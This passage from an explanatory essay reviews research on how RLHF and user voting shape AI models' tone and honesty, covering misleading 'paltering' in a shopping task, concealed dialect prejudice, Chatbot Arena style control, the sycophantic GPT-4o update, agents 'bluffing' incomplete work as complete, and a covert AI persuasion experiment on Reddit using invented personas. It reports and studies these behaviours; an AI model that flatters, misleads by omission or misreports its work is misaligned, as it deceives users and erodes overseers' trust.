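After RLHF, the index rose by 0.285. The model's beliefs were still nearly as accurate as before, so the researchers conclude that it still tracked the facts internally but was less committed to reporting them. However, a model can also raise its score by leaning towards "yes", even if its claims still depend partly on its beliefs. If the model in the example asserts three of the four statements instead of two, the index rises from 0 to about 0.42. The trained model did lean heavily towards "yes", although it still claimed the feature less often when the product lacked it than when the product had it.

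### Which misleading language did the harm

The researchers also used OpenAI's o3-mini model to label answers for four kinds of misleading language. Empty rhetoric is fluent language with no substance. Weasel words are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm claim, such as "studies suggest". Unverified claims are confident assertions made without evidence. Paltering means using true statements to mislead, as when a salesperson praises a fund's past returns and leaves out its risks. The tablets argument resembles paltering because all three neighbours may feel better, but the argument leaves out that high blood pressure usually causes no symptoms.

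All four became more common in the shopping task after RLHF. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how each one was related to the value people got from their purchases, holding the other three constant. A negative coefficient means people tended to get less value as that one increased.

| Kind of language | Increase after RLHF | Link with purchases before | Link with purchases after |
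|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Weasel words | 26.8% | −0.15 | 0.04 |
| Paltering | 57.8% | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | −0.58 | −0.53 |

Of the four kinds of language, empty rhetoric is the closest to merely polished wording, and it had no clear link with bad purchases before or after training. Misleading selections of true facts became the most harmful kind after training, and confident claims without evidence stayed almost as harmful as before. These results are evidence against the view that smooth wording alone causes the harm. Rhetoric might still make buyers less likely to notice an omission in the same answer, but a regression that treats the four kinds separately would not detect this.

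Paltering also shows why hiding a fault and making an answer persuasive are hard to separate in practice. Leaving out the fund's risks does both. A fact-checker would find nothing false in the answer, so rewarding factual accuracy alone would not discourage the omission.

The labels are uncertain. People who labelled the same answers agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, with scores of 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The AI judge matched the majority's label 70–90% of the time, and always matched it when at least 80% of the people agreed. It is much simpler to judge whether an assistant said that a camera had a feature, so the first table is stronger evidence than the second.

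The size of the effect also varied by setting. On a wider set of 2,400 scenarios covering 100 kinds of assistant, the four kinds of language increased by 7.9% to 9.9%, and on political questions by 4.1% to 9.8%. The effects were much larger in the shopping scenarios, possibly because those scenarios and the trained models came from the same earlier project. The models were again small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and they were rewarded for immediate satisfaction, which is a cruder target than a careful developer would choose.

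*Emergent Persuasion* (2025) found that fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B on examples of persuasion about only harmless subjects also made it more likely to attempt harmful persuasion. The model's score for attempting to persuade users of conspiracy theories rose from 23% to 59%, and its score for clearly harmful claims rose from 0% to 4%. The study used supervised fine-tuning rather than RLHF, and it counted attempts to persuade whether or not they would have convinced anyone.

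*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that debating models persuaded judges more often when they defended positions they already favoured. In direct comparisons, however, their arguments for positions they did not favour tended to be rated higher for quality. Preference data also consist of direct comparisons, so training on them might reward a model for arguing well against its own better judgement, which could make faults in its arguments harder to see. The experiment did not test this, because it did not train models on the ratings.

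### Better manners over the same prejudice

Harmful judgements can also survive when a model learns to stop expressing them openly. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* by adapting the matched-guise experiment. In such experiments, people listen to speakers of two dialects and judge their character, which reveals prejudices they might deny if asked. Hofmann and colleagues gave language models short texts in African American English or standard American English, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up" and its counterpart "I am so happy when I wake up". Without ever mentioning race, they measured which adjectives the models linked with each writer.

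The test gave much the same results whether the paired texts had the same meaning, which makes them close to counterfactual pairs, or different meanings, as is usual in real life. For comparison, the researchers also asked the models explicitly about African Americans.

The five words GPT-4 associated most strongly with African Americans as a named group were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For writers of African American English, the five words were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Across the models, the associations with the dialect were more negative than any stereotypes psychologists had recorded among Americans since 1933. These associations also affected the models' decisions. Models gave speakers of the dialect less prestigious jobs and, in a hypothetical murder trial, chose the death penalty for them more often.

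GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models in the comparison trained with human feedback, associated only positive adjectives with the named group and only negative ones with the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that such feedback teaches models to conceal racism without removing it. The adjectives alone can't prove that, because these models were also newer and larger than the rest. RoBERTa and T5, which had no such training, already described the named group in fairly positive terms, such as "passionate" and "artistic". The comparison does show that human feedback and a favourable answer to a direct question did not guarantee fair treatment.

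This resembles the weakness critics see in civility rules, which can stop people from stating a prejudice rudely while they go on acting on it. It is not a case of making bad arguments look sound, since the models weren't arguing for anything and no reader came to believe a bad claim. These models date from 2019 to 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in recent models. The researchers tested ten configurations of OpenAI and Anthropic models, using descriptions of people instead of dialect. In each of 6,600 sessions, a model had to work out from which of two urns someone had drawn coloured chips. Another participant reported the colour of a chip, and the model rated the report's reliability from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant the report was worthless.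 The researchers changed only the description of the participant.

In the configuration with the widest gap, the model treated the report as worthless in 46% of sessions when the participant was Black and in 9% when the participant was white. When models did assess a report, they trusted Black participants slightly more. An audit that looked only at those assessments would therefore find no prejudice against them. If a model assigned both groups a reliability of 0.8 whenever it made an assessment, the overall averages at those rates would be:

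> Black participants: 0.54 × 0.8 + 0.46 × 0.5 = 0.66
>
> White participants: 0.91 × 0.8 + 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.77

The models often explained such decisions in terms of fairness. One wrote that "the participant's race and age are not used in the assessment", although the description had changed how often models used the report. They also reacted to particular words more than to the groups those words referred to. They cited race as a reason when the description said "Black" but not when it used the Spanish word *negro*.

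Arnold and colleagues attribute this to training that discourages models from using protected characteristics, but they tested only finished models and did not compare them with versions without that training. The harm also differs from the one Hofmann and colleagues found in earlier models, which judged people by their dialect. The newer models avoided judging Black participants and lost their information as a result.

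Warning the models that reports are sometimes inaccurate made matters worse, roughly doubling the rate at which they discarded reports. It helped to tell them after each of twelve rounds whether the report had been true. By the last rounds, the gap in trust between Black and white participants with identical records had fallen below 0.02 in four of the five configurations tested this way.

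## Evidence from released models and public rankings

Outsiders can't train two versions of a commercial model and compare them, as researchers do with small models, and they seldom know which texts or rewards its developer used. Released models are still worth studying because they are stronger than most models in the experiments and their developers adjust them based on the reactions of real users.

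### How Chatbot Arena separates style from strength

Chatbot Arena shows visitors the names of the two models they are comparing only after they vote, and only votes cast before the names are revealed count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Arena's *How It Works* explains that the site shares some of this feedback with developers to help them build better models, so the votes can also affect training.

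The site uses the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate a strength for each model from the votes. If visitors like long answers, a model that writes at length wins more often and its estimated strength rises, even if its answers are no better. In August 2024, the group that ran the site introduced a correction called style control, described in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). It adds style to the formula:

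> log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ × style difference

The regression estimates γ and the models' strengths together from the votes. Length, headings, bold text and lists each have their own γ. For length, the style difference is (length A − length B) / (length A + length B), which LMSYS then rescales. Twenty extra tokens therefore count for much more when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens than when they have 500 and 520.

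Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, followed by lists (0.031), headings (0.024) and bold text (0.019). If two models are equally strong and one gives an answer that is longer by a full unit of rescaled length, the longer answer should win about 56% of the time. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because longer answers tend to contain more lists.

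These are modest advantages per vote, but they moved some models a long way. The table gives ranks from August 2024.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April preview) | 11 | 16 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

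xAI's Grok-2-mini fell twelve places, the largest move of any model. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose six, and formatting accounted for more of its low original rank than length did. Rankings also changed on the site's harder prompts, where Opus rose from 14th to 7th and GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th. The top model, a version of ChatGPT, stayed first on the overall list under every correction, so style alone doesn't explain success on the site.

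LMSYS calls the analysis observational. A model that sets out its reasoning writes longer answers and may also get more of them right, and the regression can't separate the effect of length on votes from the effect of correctness. Style control could therefore remove part of the score that the model gained by being correct. Style control also doesn't adjust for courtesy or confidence, so a model that states its guesses firmly keeps any advantage that brings.

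### Cheerful answers and neutral ones

In April 2025 LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to tone. A Gemini model sorted each chatbot's replies into five classes, from very negative to very positive, ignoring whether the subject itself was cheerful. The researchers also counted emojis, which made almost no difference. The second column of the table gives coefficients from a regression that includes length and formatting, and the third gives coefficients from one that leaves both out. The last column shows how often answers in each tone beat neutral ones.

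| Tone of the answer | With length and formatting | Without | Wins against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 0.029 | 0.042 | 64% |
| Positive | 0.015 | 0.026 | 59% |
| Neutral | −0.026 | −0.046 | |
| Negative | −0.043 | −0.052 | 36% |
| Very negative | −0.003 | 0.001 | 54% |

Voters favoured cheerful answers, but the win rates overstate how much. They aren't adjusted for model strength, so if the stronger models were also more cheerful, their wins would count as wins for cheerfulness. Length and formatting also contribute to the overstatement. When the regression includes them, the gap between the very positive and neutral coefficients shrinks from 0.088 to 0.054, and the coefficient for length is 0.238.

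The very negative answers did surprisingly well. The site, now called Arena, suggests that some users ask for insults, with prompts such as "Roast me", and favor models that comply.

These classes don't closely match courtesy. The neutral class covers calm, factual replies, which can be polite, and the positive classes are closer to warmth than to courtesy. The negative class, which includes slightly dismissive replies, comes closest to discourtesy. Negative replies lost to neutral ones 64% of the time, so voters penalised mild rudeness, though a dismissive reply may also be less helpful.

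LMArena's sample answers illustrate how a cheerful tone can mislead. Asked which actor had a Doberman called Kirk, one model praised the "delightful question" and named James Dean. It described the dog riding in Dean's Porsche and cited two biographies and a magazine archive. The story is almost certainly invented, since the dog's name suggests William Shatner, who played Captain Kirk and kept Dobermans. The enthusiasm and the list of sources make a baseless answer look researched. LMArena's example of a very negative answer is correct. It tells a user who asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time that this never happened and that the question is nonsense. LMArena chose both answers to illustrate tone, so they can't be used to estimate how often cheerful answers are wrong.

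### How the rankings treat style now

Style control has become a standard part of the main ranking. Arena returned its search ranking to the formula without style control in August 2025, but its *Leaderboard Changelog* presented this as an exception, made because style affects votes differently in search. The effects of style also seem to have lasted, as LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that the style coefficients stayed fairly stable in votes from April to July 2025.

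Arena also planned to add sentiment control to every category. But the ranking history it has since released comes only in versions with and without style control, so a cheerful tone may still raise a model's position in the published lists.

In June 2026 Arena launched a ranking of AI agents that relies less on asking people which answer they like. The agents use tools to carry out tasks such as writing and running code. Arena assigns models to sessions at random and records, among other things, whether users approve the result, whether they praise or complain, and whether the agent calls tools that don't exist. A pleasant manner could still win approval and praise, but it doesn't affect whether a tool exists. In October 2026 Arena added an Alignment Index, which tracks failures such as deceptive completion and false attribution.

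Arena's analysis of these sessions describes two faults that involve confidence. In "bluffing", an agent presents incomplete work as complete when it could have pointed out the gap. Arena calls this rarer than leaving a part unfinished, but more consequential. In "bluster", an agent sounds firm when it disagrees with a user, then gives way under pressure. Bluffing is closer to laundering, because the agent's report makes the work look better than it is. But an agent can bluff or bluster without being polite, and what in training caused either fault can't be determined from sessions on a public site.

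### A model customised for voters

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. Around the same time, a different version appeared on Chatbot Arena as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model "to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of the customised model's contests, added the public version to the site and changed their policy. The ranking now includes only models that are generally available to the public, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026).

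To find out how the versions differed, Findeis and colleagues gave the public version the prompts from the published contests and had their AI labeller compare its answers with the Arena version's. On their strength measure, which runs from −1 to 1, the Arena version scored 0.97 for being more verbose, 0.96 for using more bold and italic text, and 0.95 each for being more enthusiastic and engaging more with the user. A strength of 0.97 means the labeller found a difference in at least about 97% of pairs and almost always picked the Arena version as more verbose.

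The Arena version was also less formal (−0.37) and followed requested formats a little less strictly (−0.14). It admitted limits or uncertainty about as often as the public version (−0.03). Meta's customised model was therefore warmer and more polished, but no more formally polite. When LMArena controlled for tone, emojis, length and formatting, the model fell in the ranking.

This is good evidence that pressure to win votes can affect a commercial model's manners. The comparison covers only finished answers, so it can't show which training step produced the difference. No one compared how well the two versions supported their claims, and a long, excited answer to a question about blood pressure might contain the same medical advice as a short one.

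Meta's case was unusual because two versions existed at the same time, but tone also changes between ordinary releases. Findeis and colleagues used 500 prompts to compare Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini models released over about a year. The three families came to compliment users at similar rates but still differed in their use of bold and italics. ChatGPT's personality changed more over time than the others'.

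### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Problems were clear by Sunday 27 April, so the company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI described the updated model's answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous". Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

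OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the shift towards sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreement.

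In an invented example of how this can happen, a user writes that they have stopped taking their blood-pressure tablets because three neighbours felt better without theirs. The primary signal scores a reply that corrects the user at 0.8 and one that congratulates them at 0.3. The thumbs signal scores the correction at 0.4 and the congratulations at 0.9.

| Weight on the thumbs signal | Correcting reply | Congratulating reply |
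|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 60% | 0.56 | 0.66 |

The primary signal for each reply is the same in every row, but once the thumbs signal has more than half the weight, training favours congratulating the user. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but the user in this example can't tell that the congratulating reply is worse.

OpenAI's tests before release missed the model's sycophancy. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model, as one would expect if it was flattering them. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called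 that the wrong decision. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the measurements look good.

The testers' reaction matters most for the question of tone, because the change in manner they noticed turned out to accompany a change in judgement. OpenAI's account is also unusually direct evidence that a feedback signal can push a widely used model towards pleasing people, because the company could see its own training. But OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it doesn't report retraining the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the sycophancy disappeared. The account also doesn't show whether users came to believe weaker arguments, since it covers only what the model wrote and how people rated it.

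### What developers tell their models about tact

OpenAI already discouraged sycophancy in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should act. The 2025 versions say that a model exists to help users, not to flatter them, and that its tone may change with the way a user phrases a question but the facts in its answers shouldn't.

In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". Claude may choose what to emphasise and put it kindly, but it should not tell white lies. It should also avoid creating false impressions through selective framing or technically true statements. This rule covers paltering, the most harmful kind of misleading language in the shopping experiment.

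Both companies thus let a model soften an answer's wording but not change its facts, much as Isley and colleagues separate social from substantive sycophancy. Requested persuasion is an exception, since Anthropic's constitution doesn't treat a persuasive essay as a lie if the user asked for it and both sides understand that it isn't Claude's own view. That is reasonable for a debating student, who knows what they asked for. But the user can post the essay on a forum, where readers see a polished case for a weak conclusion and don't know that it was requested. Rules about honesty between a model and its user give those readers little protection.

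A written rule affects a model only through training and testing. The GPT-4o update broke OpenAI's rule because the reward signals favored behavior the rule prohibited and OpenAI didn't test for that behavior. Developers' written rules are therefore evidence of what they want, but a poor guide to how often their models comply.

### A covert experiment on ChangeMyView

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI-written arguments could persuade people on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum that requires civil discussion and where users mark a changed mind with a delta. *Can AI Change Your View?*, their extended abstract, reports that their accounts commented on 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025 without revealing that AI had written the comments.

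The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies were based only on the post. Personalised replies also used another model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their earlier posts and comments. Both kinds came from a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The third kind came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas. In every case, the system drafted 16 replies, an AI judge picked one through a knockout tournament, and an account posted it after a delay of at least ten minutes.

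| Source of the comment | Share that won a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI tuned on winning comments | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human commenters | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The comparison with people is less secure than the comparison between the three kinds of AI reply, because human commenters were not assigned to posts at random. The human figure also includes hasty comments, whereas each AI comment was chosen as the best of 16 drafts. Even so, generic AI replies did better than about 96% of the forum's experts, meaning active users who had already won at least 30 deltas. The results allow for how quickly the AI accounts replied, but they cover only 478 posts because the researchers dropped those that were later deleted. If people who disliked a reply were more likely to delete their posts, the true rates would be lower.

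At least one comment won a delta with little support. In a discussion reproduced in the abstract, about whether teachers of scarce subjects should earn more, a commenter asserted without evidence that unequal pay "breeds resentment" between departments. The poster awarded a delta because the comment raised factors the poster had ignored. Another user objected that the comment described one resentful teacher, not a problem with the policy.

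The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025 and complained to the university. They objected that the researchers had manipulated people who had not agreed to take part, on a forum that required users to disclose AI-written comments. Some accounts had also invented personal histories, including those of a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and according to the abstract a researcher reviewed every comment to keep out harmful or unethical content. The university later gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish the full study.

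The false histories also make the persuasion rates harder to interpret. A reader who believes that a trauma counsellor is describing real patients has been given false evidence, not ordinary evidence in a pleasant tone. The experiment didn't compare comments with and without such claims, and it didn't vary courtesy. The civility rules didn't expose the accounts, because a polite comment doesn't break them even if its author is invented. According to the abstract, no user said they suspected that AI had written the comments.

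The fine-tuned model is the closest test of whether polite training text makes a model persuasive, because it was trained on successful comments from a moderated, civil forum. It persuaded people about half as often as the generic replies did. This counts against the idea but doesn't rule it out, because the generic replies came from three models instead of one, and developers had already trained all of those models to be polite.
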